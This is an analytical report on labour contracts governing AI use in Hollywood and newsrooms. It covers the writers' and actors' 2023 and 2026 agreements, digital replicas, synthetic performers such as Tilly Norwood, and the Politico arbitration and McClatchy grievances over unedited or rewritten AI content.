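Copyright law would not have protected the writers' fees. The US Copyright Office registers the human-written parts of a work that also contains AI text, so a studio could have paid a writer $46,152 to rewrite a chatbot's screenplay and still owned rights in the writer's contribution. Article 72 prevents studios from saving money this way. The studios seem unlikely to have volunteered this rule, since they had offered only a yearly meeting before the strike.

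The clause's effect on what studios do is harder to establish. In 2025, Written By reported that the union had met separately with every major studio and had seen no evidence that any of them was generating written material with AI or assigning writers to work on it. The higher fee may have deterred them, or they may have had no such plans. The union also relies heavily on what studios disclose and what its members notice, which might not reveal AI drafts that never reached a writer.

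No publicly known arbitration ruling tests Article 72. The union's AI page, updated on November 13, 2026, lists letters, court briefs and legislative campaigns but no arbitration. That is weak evidence that none has taken place, because the list covers policy work and parties often keep arbitrations private. Without a ruling, it remains uncertain exactly what terms such as "written material" and "the basis for writing" cover.

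### The fight over training data

Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so writers often cannot sue an AI company that copies their scripts. In November 2024 The Atlantic reported that AI companies, including Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, had trained models on a collection of film and television subtitles. The collection held dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes, according to Screen Daily.

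On December 11 the union wrote to the heads of Disney, Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount, NBCUniversal, Sony and Amazon MGM Studios, urging them to take immediate legal action. It complained that the studios "have done nothing to stop this theft" (Los Angeles Times, 2024) and said it was time for them to "come off the sidelines" (TheWrap, *WGA Calls on Studios to Take ‘Immediate Legal Action’ on AI Companies*).

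The union based its letter partly on the contract, arguing that studios hold certain rights in writers' work "in trust" and must defend them, according to The A.V. Club's *Writers Guild demands studios start suing tech companies for AI plagiarism*. If an arbitrator accepted that reading, a studio that did nothing could be in breach, but the letter itself could not force anyone to sue. Disney and Universal sued the AI company Midjourney in June 2025 over images of their characters, not over scripts.

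If lawsuits establish that a studio can stop an AI company from using its scripts, the studio can also charge for permission, but the 2023 agreement did not give writers a share of that money.

### The 2026 agreement

The WGA and the AMPTP reached their next agreement without a strike, announcing a tentative deal on April 4, 2026, after less than a month of talks (Ulaby, 2026, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*). Members later ratified the agreement, which runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030, a year longer than the usual three-year term.

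Health insurance was the union's main concern. The industry had contracted, leaving fewer writers with jobs, and the cost of care had risen 13 percent a year since 2019. In its summary of the deal, the WGA projected that the health fund would receive at least $321 million in additional contributions over the four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. On AI, it reported that the agreement kept all the 2023 protections and added a duty to notify the union about certain licenses.

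The memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2026) defines that duty narrowly. A company must give written notice if it is paid to license scripts covered by the agreement to an outside firm for training a generative AI system that is commercially available to the public and creates new outputs. The union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the license, including "remuneration, if any". The company may insist on confidentiality.

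Suppose a studio sells an AI company the right to train a public chatbot on 1,000 scripts for $20 million. The studio has to notify the union, which can ask for a meeting and request a share for the writers. The studio can refuse and keep the whole $20 million. The union cannot veto the license, and it may not learn of the deal until after the studio has signed, because the clause sets no deadline for the notice.

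This clause would not require notice if the studio trained an in-house model on the same scripts, licensed them to an affiliated company, or gave them to an AI company for free. The union could still ask about these uses at its twice-yearly meetings.

Some accounts of the deal claim much more than it contains. The website AI Productivity says companies cannot feed scripts into AI systems without authorization under the agreement's licensing framework, but the agreement has no such framework. The union's own AI page is also imprecise. It describes the duty as written notice "including any remuneration for writers", which could suggest that the notice must announce a payment. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* describes the deal better, calling licensing "slightly more onerous" for studios than before.

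The notice still has some value, because without it studios could sell training rights without the union knowing, and the union can't bargain over a market it doesn't know about. A notice might also help a writer claim that the studio had no right to license a particular script, since the 2026 agreement leaves the 2023 reservation of rights in place. A studio might reply that the parties have now dealt with licenses expressly, which is the one exception to that reservation. The example about writers with reserved rights would make this argument difficult, at least against those writers.

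The sharpest criticism came from the World Socialist Web Site, where *Writers Guild of America suddenly announces new contract with studios* (Wells, 2026) called the early settlement a "preemptive capitulation" meant to head off a broader confrontation. By settling nearly a month before its contract expired, the union gave up the chance to use a strike deadline to press for a veto or a guaranteed payment. But a strike over training licenses would have been expensive for members who were already short of work, and the union had a health fund to rescue. It got substantial money for the fund but very little on AI.

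On October 29, 2026, the union joined the unions representing actors, directors and musicians in a brief supporting The New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI, arguing that AI companies had trained models on their members' work without consent. It also backed Thomson Reuters in a similar case against Ross Intelligence in November 2025. If the courts decide that AI companies need permission to train on copyrighted work, studios will be able to charge more for their scripts, but under the current agreement the writers would still have to ask for a share of the proceeds.

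## Writing rules for digital copies of actors and invented performers

Article 72 stops studios from paying writers less when a machine produces the first draft. Actors faced an additional problem, because studios could copy the actors themselves. A studio can scan an actor in one afternoon and use the scan to put them in scenes it adds months later. Generative AI can also produce a convincing performer who doesn't resemble any particular person. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has negotiated rules on both practices with film studios, advertisers and video game companies, with different terms for each.

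### The 2023 strike

SAG-AFTRA called its strike against the studios on July 13, 2023, ten weeks into the writers' strike. The treatment of background actors, or extras, became one of the best-known issues. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, studios wanted to scan them, pay them for half a day, and reuse the scans for any purpose, including AI training. The AMPTP, which bargained for the studios, denied at the time that it had proposed unlimited reuse. The union demanded informed consent and fair pay whenever a studio made a digital copy of an actor.

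The strike lasted 118 days, according to SAG-AFTRA. The settlement's AI terms run about 17 pages and are printed in full in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023). Actors got much of what they had asked for on consent and pay, but with a long list of exceptions.

### Four kinds of digital performer

The 2023 agreement sorts digital performers by whether they copy a real person and whether that person is working on the film. A studio makes an employment-based replica of an actor it has hired, with the actor's physical participation (usually a scan), and uses it in scenes the actor never performed. Background actors have their own version of this category. An independently created replica is a recognizable copy of an actor who has no job on the film. A synthetic performer seems human but is not recognizable as any real person, and no human supplies its voice.

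| Digital performer | Notice and consent | Pay under the 2023 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Employment-based replica | 48 hours' notice of the scan; the actor's consent to the scan and to new scenes | The days the actor would have worked, plus residuals |
| Independently created replica | The actor's written consent before use, except for uses such as satire and biography | Whatever the actor can negotiate |
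| Background actor's replica | 48 hours' notice of the scan; the actor's consent to the scan and to new scenes | A day's pay for a separate scanning day; more if the replica plays a principal role |
| Synthetic performer | Notice to the union, which may bargain | Whatever the union can negotiate, "if any" |

Residuals are the payments actors receive when a studio releases a film or episode in further markets.

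Consent must be "clear and conspicuous", and the actor must sign or initial it separately from the rest of the contract. The studio must also give a "reasonably specific description" of what the replica will do. The studio needs new consent to use the replica in another film. It can collect that consent when it hires the actor only if both films belong to an identified set, such as a trilogy. The timing matters because most actors have the least bargaining power when they are trying to get a job. Consent still applies after the actor dies unless the actor limited it. If the actor died without giving consent, the studio must ask whoever controls the actor's rights, or the union if nobody can find that person.

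Background actors got weaker terms. The agreement sets no fee for using an extra's replica in a crowd in the same film. If the studio uses the replica in a principal role, it owes the minimum for a day performer (an actor hired by the day) for each day the part would have taken, plus residuals. Studios also promised not to use a replica to avoid hiring the person they copied, or to replace the extras they must hire on union terms for a scene.

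That last promise is hard to enforce because an extra who isn't called back for a second day cannot easily tell whether the production used a replica instead or the director cut the scene. The rules also exempt "tiling", in which editors repeat footage of one group of extras to make a crowd look bigger.

### Three days of work by a replica

Suppose a studio hires an actor for one day at $1,500, somewhat above the union minimum, to play a hotel clerk. It notifies her 48 hours before scanning her, and she signs a consent form. If the studio scans her on the day she films, the session counts as work time. If it brings her in on another day, it generally owes her another $1,500.

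The director then adds scenes with the clerk, and the replica performs them. The studio estimates that the scenes would have taken her three days in person, so it owes her 3 × $1,500 = $4,500 on top of her original fee. The money counts as wages, and her residuals reflect four days of work instead of one.

The studio makes the estimate in good faith, using objective criteria. If it estimates two days, she gets $3,000, and the union would have to go to arbitration to challenge that. The estimate also leaves out overtime and idle days. An actor who films in person on Monday, Wednesday and Friday may be entitled to pay for Tuesday and Thursday too, for a total of $7,500, compared with $4,500 for three days of work by her replica. The rule removes most of the saving on an actor's daily wage, but a studio can still save on scheduling, travel and the cost of reopening a set.

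Another actor could get no extra pay for the same three days of replica work. Guest stars on one-hour television shows often receive a fee that covers up to eight days. If one works for three days and a replica does the equivalent of three more, the fee already covers all six. The studio also owes nothing for using a replica within a scene the actor performed, for example to move the clerk from the front seat of a car to the back.

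### What an actor can refuse

SAG-AFTRA concedes in its *FAQs on AI* that a studio may turn down an actor who refuses a scan, but adds that studios already made scanning a condition of employment, only less openly. Actors now learn of the requirement in advance and can decide whether they still want the job. The studio owns the replica, so the actor's consent works as an exception to the studio's copyright.

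A main objection to the 2023 deal was that every future job might require consent to AI. A statement quoted by Screen Daily (2023) called this a "Faustian bargain," and Bleeding Cool (2023) reported that the actor Matthew Modine had announced he would vote against the deal. The objection is strongest for actors with little bargaining power. A star can refuse a scan and keep the part, but a day performer who refuses may lose it to someone who agrees. Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026) mentions a non-binding ballot in which British actors considered refusing together.

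The consent requirement also has exceptions. A studio does not need consent for ordinary editing, such as cosmetic touch-ups or noise reduction, or for altering dialogue to suit a particular market, such as cutting talk of a plane crash from an in-flight version. It also does not need consent for a change that leaves a performance "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". When a studio breaks the rules, the 2023 agreement limits the remedy to money. If the clerk's replica appears in a scene she would never have agreed to, an arbitrator can order the studio to pay her but cannot make it remove the scene.

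### How the 2026 agreement closed gaps

The next agreement came without a strike. Talks began on February 9, 2026, paused in March and ended on May 2, according to the AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that members ratified the deal on June 4. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the new AI terms, several of which fix wording in the 2023 agreement.

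One fix in the 2026 agreement covers replicas made without a scan. Under the 2023 definitions, an employment-based replica required the actor's physical participation, and an independently created one required that the actor have no job on the film. A studio that built a copy of an actor in its film from its own footage of her could have argued that the copy fit neither definition. The 2026 agreement treats such a copy as employment-based, so the consent and pay rules for employment-based replicas apply.

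The union also narrowed the meaning of "scripted". Suppose the clerk filmed a scene in which she tells a detective that the hotel is full. The studio later rewrites the scene so that she identifies the killer, and alters her lips and voice to match. Under the 2023 wording, the studio could have argued that it didn't need her consent because the altered scene followed the new script. Now the only script that counts is one she received by the last day she performed the scene.

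In 2023, a studio needed an actor's consent to use an independently created replica, but the fee was open to negotiation, so an unknown actor might have accepted very little. The studio must now pay at least the day performer's minimum, plus residuals if a person would have earned them for the same performance. Without this minimum, using an independently created replica could have been cheaper than hiring the same actor and then making a replica.

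The 2023 agreement let a studio use a replica to dub an actor into another language without the actor's consent. The new agreement requires consent, but only for productions that start principal photography on or after July 1, 2027. A season filmed in June 2027 and released in 2028 would still fall under the old rule.

The new strike rule protects the union as well as its members. In 2023 the union told members that a studio could use an actor's replica during a strike if the actor had already consented to that use. Studios could therefore have collected consent before a contract expired and used replicas to finish their films, much as record companies stockpiled recordings before the musicians' ban of 1942. Now studios may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. They may still make small changes that never needed consent.

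Studios must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone. The rule might discourage a studio from scanning a whole cast out of habit, but "we may need reshoots" could be enough, and the studio does not have to volunteer its reason when hiring. Under other new terms, studios must keep replicas secure and may not use a child actor's replica in nude or sexual scenes. A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the contract's rules in writing.

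### Tilly Norwood and the test for synthetic performers

Tilly Norwood is an AI-generated "actress" whose debut in 2025 caused an outcry among actors. SAG-AFTRA responded that Norwood was not an actor but a computer-generated character, trained on performers' work without permission or pay. The union's contracts can limit what happens if a company that has signed them wants to cast such a character, but they don't stop anyone else from creating one.

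The 2023 agreement set only slight limits on synthetic performers. A studio that wanted to use one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". The studio also needed a real actor's consent, but only if someone prompted the AI system with that actor's name and a facial feature, and the feature was recognizable in the result.

Before the 2026 talks, observers expected the union to demand what people in Hollywood called the "Tilly Tax", which would require a production that used a synthetic performer to pay an actor's full fee into a fund. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports, citing two studio sources, that the AMPTP refused to consider it because studios had only hypothetical plans to use such performers. Instead, producers agreed that they "do not intend" to use a Synthetic, as the contract now calls such a performer,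 in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.

Although "do not intend" is an odd phrase in a binding contract, the union probably has the better argument that it binds the studios. A studio could say that it meant what it said when it signed and later changed its mind. But the agreement lets the union seek damages if a producer violates any of these commitments, and that remedy would mean little if a studio could escape it by changing its plans. Arbitrators usually avoid reading one term in a way that makes another pointless.

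The agreement does not define "significant additional value", but the studio must prove it, and the value must go beyond what a digital replica of a real actor could provide. If a studio wants a Synthetic for a fall that would kill a stunt performer, the union can answer that a member's replica could take the same fall, and that the member would then have consent rights and pay. A studio would have a better case if the character were an AI, an example that Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, gave TheWrap.

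The hardest case is a studio that wants synthetic waiters simply because they are cheaper. The wording helps the union, since the value must go "to the motion picture", and a lower payroll benefits the studio. But the studio could reply that it spent the savings on a better battle scene. An explicit rule that savings do not count as value would have settled the question.

The definition also leaves a way around the test, because a character with a human voice is not a Synthetic. A studio could hire someone to voice an AI-generated body. The voice actor would work on union terms, but the studio would not have to justify doing without an actor on screen. Producers agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and promised that humans would continue to perform work under the contract. TheWrap reports that producers will use union performers "overwhelmingly", but the talent agents'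 summary gives no number or share that an arbitrator could apply.

### Why damages matter, and why some actors wanted a ban

The most useful change may be that the union can seek damages "not necessarily" limited to what a human would have earned. Suppose a role would pay an actor $20,000, and a studio thinks it has an even chance of convincing an arbitrator that a Synthetic adds enough value. If damages could never exceed the actor's pay, the studio's expected damages would be $10,000, so breaking the rule would be cheaper than hiring an actor. If an arbitrator might award $100,000, the expected damages rise to $50,000, and hiring an actor is cheaper. The agreement does not promise an award that large.

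Crabtree-Ireland argues that this uncertainty alone deters studios, because a company that casts a Synthetic takes a risk it can't measure. He also told TheWrap that Synthetics and replicas have nearly the same capabilities, which would make it hard for a Synthetic to pass the test. He estimates that bargaining and possible arbitration would take about a month, and a production would have to plan its sets and crew around that delay. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, sees the process as a way to deal with real projects as they arise and to prepare firmer rules for the next contract.

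Some members had wanted a ban since the 2023 strike. A ban would be easier to enforce because nobody would have to judge artistic value, as the test requires. The test also allows a Synthetic to take a human role sometimes, and what it allows could change as the technology improves. A month's delay is a nuisance for a small production but may not matter much to one that spends a year on visual effects.

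The union gave two reasons in 2023 for not seeking a ban. It said federal labor law might not let it insist on one, because some uses of AI are mandatory subjects of bargaining and others are not. It also said it could not control companies outside its contracts. The first reason is only partly convincing, because a clause that reserved human roles for actors would resemble the work-preservation clauses that the Supreme Court upheld for carpenters and dockworkers. The second is stronger, since a ban could raise costs for unionized studios while their non-union rivals used AI without restriction. The union also lacked the power to win a ban, and could not even get the studios to agree to a fee.

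### The fee that advertisers accepted

Advertisers had already agreed to something like the Tilly Tax a year earlier. The 2025 commercials contract, which SAG-AFTRA (2025) summarizes, runs for three years from April 1, 2025. An advertiser that puts a synthetic performer in a commercial with at least one human on camera must pay one and a half session fees (the basic payment for a day's work) plus the usual benefit contributions. It also owes any applicable use and holding fees, which actors earn when a commercial runs or stays available to run.

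Suppose the session fee is $1,000. At the standard contribution rate of 23.5 percent, a human costs the advertiser $1,235 before use and holding fees. A synthetic performer costs $1,852.50, or 50 percent more. The money goes to the union's benefit plans, much as the fee that record companies paid in the 1940s went into a fund, and the actor who lost the part receives nothing directly. The higher fee removes the saving on the actor, but an advertiser that generates a whole commercial still saves on cameras, crew and locations.

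Those commercials have no fixed fee. If no human appears on camera, the advertiser only has to bargain in good faith over how much to contribute, so the contract is least specific about the commercials that replace the most actors. It forbids using synthetic performers "primarily or materially" to save money, but the specified penalty is what a human would have earned, paid to the benefit plans. A large company might treat that as an ordinary expense, whereas film studios can't be sure how much an arbitrator would make them pay.

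The advertiser must pay the actor at least one and a half session fees for each commercial in which the actor's replica performs, unless the original session already covered the work. It also owes use and holding fees. In a statement from SAG-AFTRA (2025), Crabtree-Ireland called these payments "a price tag on digital replica use". The advertiser must delete the replica within 90 days after permission to keep it expires.

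| Question | Film and television, 2026 | Commercials, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the actor earn from a replica? | The days the actor would have worked | At least 1.5 session fees per commercial, plus use and holding fees |
| When may the employer invent a performer? | If it adds "significant additional value" | If saving money is not a main reason, and for a fee |
| May the employer train AI on performances? | Yes, with notice of some paid licenses | Only with the union's consent |
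| What happens to replicas in a strike? | No use where consent is required | Consent to new performances is suspended |

In 2023 the studios agreed only to meet the actors' union to discuss what payment, "if any", they might make for using performances to train systems that create synthetic performers. The 2026 agreement also requires them to notify the union of paid licenses to unaffiliated companies for training public, commercial systems, the same narrow duty that the writers got.

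Since that duty does not cover in-house training, a studio could train its own model on forty years of members' performances and use it to generate Synthetics without having to notify the union of the training. The union would learn of it only through the twice-yearly meetings, or when the studio gave notice that it wanted to cast one of the Synthetics. An advertiser covered by the commercials contract would need the union's permission before it started training.

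### The video game strike

The film agreement did not cover video games, because game companies bargain under a separate contract. Performers who provide voices and movements for games went on strike over AI in July 2024 against companies including Activision, Electronic Arts and Epic Games (Kim, 2025, *Screen Actors Guild Reaches Tentative Deal With Video Game Firms*). The strike lasted almost three times as long as the film actors' strike. The union suspended it in June 2025, a day after reaching a tentative deal (PC Gamer, 2025, *Videogame voice actors strike suspended following agreement with game companies*).

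Like the musicians in 1943, the union signed smaller companies first. After nine months, its interim and low-budget agreements, which included AI terms, covered more than 195 games. This kept some members working and showed that some developers could accept the terms, but the largest companies held out for two more months. The strike also divided voice actors. Jennifer Hale, who voices the hero of the Mass Effect games, complained in Kotaku (2025) that people were vilifying one another over their differences.

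A film has a fixed number of scenes, but a game character with an AI voice can answer players indefinitely. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes the resulting rules. A company that uses a copy of a performer's voice pays by the line, and a line is roughly ten words. If the copy delivers 3,000 words of new dialogue, the company owes the performer for about 300 lines.

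Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must report which characters used replicas and how it calculated the pay. A performer can check a line count more easily than a film studio's estimate of how many days a scene would have taken.

A company asking for consent must disclose whether the replica will speak in real time, as a chatbot does, and whether it will use profanity or racial slurs. For most uses in future games, the company cannot collect consent when it first hires the performer. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike, according to Comics Beat's *Video game industry actors pass SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* (2025). Film actors got comparable protection a year later. The video game contract runs until October 31, 2028.

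### Darth Vader in Fortnite

While the strike was still on, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite. Players could speak to the character, and AI generated its answers in a copy of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died in 2024, and his family had approved. Players soon got the character to swear, and Epic quickly moved to stop it.

In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed its charge with the National Labor Relations Board against Llama Productions, the Epic company that employed union performers on the game. The union complained that other members had earned a living by imitating Vader in games, and that Llama had replaced their work without bargaining. It did not dispute the family's right to license the voice.

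Consent rules do little to address that complaint. They give rights to the person whose voice a company copies, or to that person's heirs, who may be glad to sell. The actor who would have done the imitation has no say. A right to bargain over replacement would protect that actor, which is why the charge mattered beyond one character.

The charge has not led to a Board ruling on that right. About three weeks after the union filed it, the strike ended with a contract that regulates voices generated in real time, which makes another AI voice like Vader's more expensive and easier to monitor.

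### The animation contracts

Television animation was the last of these contracts to catch up. In 2024, voice actors got their first AI terms written specifically for animation. Lang (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* that the new deal adds the improvements from the 2026 live-action agreement and keeps the terms designed for animation. Ray (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* that members approved it on October 29, along with a basic cable animation contract.

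Some of the borrowed terms suit voice actors well. A strict definition of "scripted" is valuable to them because a studio can replace a line of cartoon dialogue without changing the picture, and consent to dubbing matters because their voice is the whole performance. The test for Synthetics fits less well, because the live-action version covers characters that appear to be human performers in human roles, and a cartoon's characters may all be animals.

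Both animation contracts and the film and television agreement run until June 30, 2030. The studios had asked for four years instead of the usual three, and the union agreed once the studios made the extra year worthwhile, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The extra year gives actors security, but they have also accepted an undefined test for synthetic performers until 2030, although the technology changes every few months. The commercials contract expires in spring 2028, so advertisers will probably be the first to renegotiate what an invented performer costs.

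## Enforcing an AI clause in the newsroom

No arbitration ruling on the screenwriters' AI clause is publicly known. Journalists at Politico, a US political news outlet owned by the German publisher Axel Springer, have taken their own AI clause through every stage, from grievance to ruling to remedy. They won, and Politico agreed to give up both disputed AI products, but the process took 21 months.

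### What Politico had promised

Politico's journalists belong to the PEN Guild, a union formed in 2021 whose members ratified their first contract in 2024. *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a press release from the NewsGuild, the national journalists' union, summarizes the contract's two AI rules. Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. When it uses AI in newsgathering, it must follow its own ethical standards and have a human oversee the work.

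Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human* quotes the newsgathering rule in full. The rule applies to AI that "Politico or its employees" use, and its examples of newsgathering are the "collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information". Both phrases mattered when Politico argued that the rule did not cover one of its tools.

The notice rule probably doesn't give the union a veto, since Politico could still launch a tool after an impasse. The newsgathering rule still applies after launch, so Politico can't drop human oversight during the contract unless the union agrees.

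### Two tools that nobody edited

Politico introduced Live Summaries, running event coverage written by an AI system, during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and used them again for the vice presidential debate that October. It posted them near the top of its home page without human editing. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's style guide bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people, according to The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). Politico removed these errors without using its usual corrections process.

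In March 2025, Politico launched the Capitol AI Report-Builder, which it developed with the company CapitolAI. Subscribers to Politico Pro, the outlet's paid policy service, could use it to generate 500-word reports with headlines and citations to articles by Politico's journalists. No editor checked the reports. Some treated Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law. Others described what nonexistent groups were lobbying for.

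These errors harmed readers most directly, but the union treated them as a labor issue. Amos Laor, a lawyer for its Washington-Baltimore local, argued that journalists' reputations and their ability to do their jobs depend on the newsroom's ethical standards. Report-Builder's citations support his argument, because citing reporters' articles in a false report can make them look responsible for its mistakes.

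### The defense that Report-Builder was outside the newsroom

*Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) relays testimony that Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, gave at the hearing on July 11, 2025. Asked whether he would publish some of Report-Builder's faulty output as articles, Schatz said no, because it "does not reflect reality". MediaPost's *AI Fail* also quotes him as saying, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article." But he argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply to the tool because it sat "outside the newsroom", since product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output.

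Part of this defense is circular, because the union's complaint was that nobody reviewed the reports, and Politico cited that lack of review as a reason the contract did not require any. Politico had a better argument based on the word "newsgathering". Report-Builder drew on articles that Politico's journalists had already reported and published, so their newsgathering was arguably over before the tool ran. The union could answer that the rule covers the "organization" of information, which is most of what Report-Builder did, and that it applies to AI used by "Politico", not only by the newsroom.

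The arbitrator sided with the union on both tools. CWA, the national union's parent organization, reports that he found Politico in violation for failing to give 60 days' notice to bargain and for launching technology to perform tasks without human oversight. He called some of Report-Builder's output "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. He also wrote that AI clearly wins if the goal is speed and accuracy can be sacrificed, but that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match people on accuracy and accountability.

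The arbitrator applied the oversight rule to Report-Builder, rejecting the idea that an employer can avoid the rule by having engineers build the tool. The passages the union released concern the quality of the output and do not show how he interpreted "newsgathering", which makes the ruling less useful to a union whose contract has similar wording. His comments on accuracy may also carry less weight as AI improves, but an employer that gives no notice breaks the notice rule however good its tool is.

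### Why the remedy took another six months

| Date | Event | Days since the convention opened |
|---|---|---|
| August 19, 2024 | The Democratic convention opens; Live Summaries debut during it | 0 |
| October 1, 2024 | Live Summaries cover the vice presidential debate | 43 |
| March 2025 | Report-Builder goes live | About 200 |
| July 11, 2025 | Arbitration hearing | 326 |
| November 26, 2025 | The arbitrator rules for the union | 464 |
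| May 22, 2026 | The union announces that Politico will give up both tools | 641 |

The delay mattered more for Report-Builder than for Live Summaries. The NewsGuild reported in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* that Politico would shut down Report-Builder and would not "revive" Live Summaries, which suggests that Politico had already stopped using the summaries. Report-Builder lasted about 14 months, almost six of them after the arbitrator ruled against it. If Politico had given notice, it could have launched the tool two months later, though only with human oversight.

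The ruling established that Politico had broken the contract, but the two sides then had to negotiate the remedy. Arbitrators often split a case this way and step back in only if the parties can't agree. Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and would keep their commitments, but also that "we must adapt quickly", according to Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*.

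An unfair dismissal is easier to put right, because arbitrators have been ordering employers to rehire people for decades and can calculate lost wages from a payslip. In August 2026 an arbitrator ordered The Washington Post to reinstate Karen Attiah, a columnist it had fired over social media posts (Williams, 2026), and to give her back pay. The union local for Politico's journalists had helped represent her, and the ruling came about two months after a June hearing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

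The arbitrator in the Politico case could not simply restore lost wages, because nobody had lost any. He could have ordered the company to start bargaining while Report-Builder kept running, ordered the tool offline until bargaining finished, required an editor to check each report, or awarded money. Unless the contract specifies one of these remedies, a cautious arbitrator has good reason to let the parties try to agree on a remedy first.

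The union did well in the negotiations. The settlement ended Report-Builder, whereas the contract would probably have let Politico keep it if the company had bargained and assigned people to check the reports. Politico may have decided that on-demand reports weren't worth selling if an editor had to read each one first.

The settlement covers only those two products. In November 2026 Politico announced that it was testing letting some subscribers to its energy service use its journalism inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. If one of those chatbots garbles an article, Politico could argue that the subscriber, not Politico, was using the AI. The notice rule might still apply, but the union would have to show that the new service materially affects its members' jobs or could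 lead to layoffs.

### McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent

McClatchy, which owns about 30 US newspapers, introduced an AI tool in early 2026 that rewrites its reporters' articles. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes how this Content Scaling Agent works. An editor or reporter gives it links to one or more McClatchy articles and chooses up to five target audiences. The tool, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, then produces a new version of 200 to 1,500 words, a bulleted summary, a video script, or an explainer written to do well on Google. The Miami Herald used it to turn a story of nearly 1,100 words about the scales in Publix supermarkets into a 212-word list.

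Unlike Politico's tools, McClatchy's is supposed to have a human check everything before publication. The unions mainly objected that McClatchy had introduced it without the advance notice their contracts require for major technological changes. By the end of April, unions at the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee, the Kansas City Star, the Idaho Statesman and several papers in Washington state had filed grievances, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026).

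The cases may depend on the meaning of "major". McClatchy's executives have described the tool as "Grammarly on steroids", referring to the grammar-checking software, and its help page compares it to a word processor. These descriptions would help the company argue that the change was small. But the executive who presented the tool to staff on March 17 also told them that journalists who embraced it would win and that "defiant" ones would fall behind. An arbitrator might doubt that a minor update could decide people's careers. No ruling on these grievances is publicly known.

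The Sacramento journalists got a faster result from a different part of their contract, which lets them take their names off stories. On March 27, ten days after the staff meeting, more than 30 of them told management they would withhold their bylines from anything the tool produced, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. They could exercise this right without an arbitrator. The Bee now credits the editor and discloses the use of AI.

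At the non-union Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, the AI versions carried the original reporter's name. All seven of the paper's journalists then asked McClatchy to recognize a union, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*.

Withholding a byline changes what readers learn about a story but does not stop the company from publishing it. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, told employees that the company owned their work and would use it with or without their names. Bryan Clark of the Idaho Statesman told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters there feared refusing would make them fall behind in page views, which managers track.

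On September 10, McClatchy laid off more than 90 union members at 17 publications, about 40 percent of its unionized staff, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, and that the Tacoma paper lost its city hall reporter.

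It is hard to say how much AI had to do with the cuts. An executive wrote to staff that McClatchy was investing in journalism that is "difficult to replicate", which might mean leaving the rest to machines. Ariane Lange, a reporter and union officer at the Sacramento Bee, said AI was "clearly part of the plan", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future*. But newspapers were cutting staff long before generative AI. A right to notice of new technology would not have prevented these layoffs, and even a union with a clause against AI layoffs would have to prove that AI caused them, as the Washington booksellers would.

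### Why a company policy is not enough

Some news organizations prefer to keep their AI rules out of union contracts. The New York Times already prohibits its newsroom from using generative AI without human guidance and review. When its union proposed putting a human oversight rule in the contract, management resisted, arguing that it needed flexibility as the technology changed. ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, Tyson Evans, similarly told Columbia Journalism Review that it was "just too soon" to make commitments in a multiyear contract.

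The objection that contract language on AI will go out of date is fair for a clause about a particular product, which could be obsolete within months. It is less convincing against a general requirement for human oversight, which can apply to almost any tool. The employer may really want the freedom to stop paying for human review once AI makes fewer mistakes. It could negotiate for that when the contract expires, but if the requirement were only company policy, it could change it at any time.

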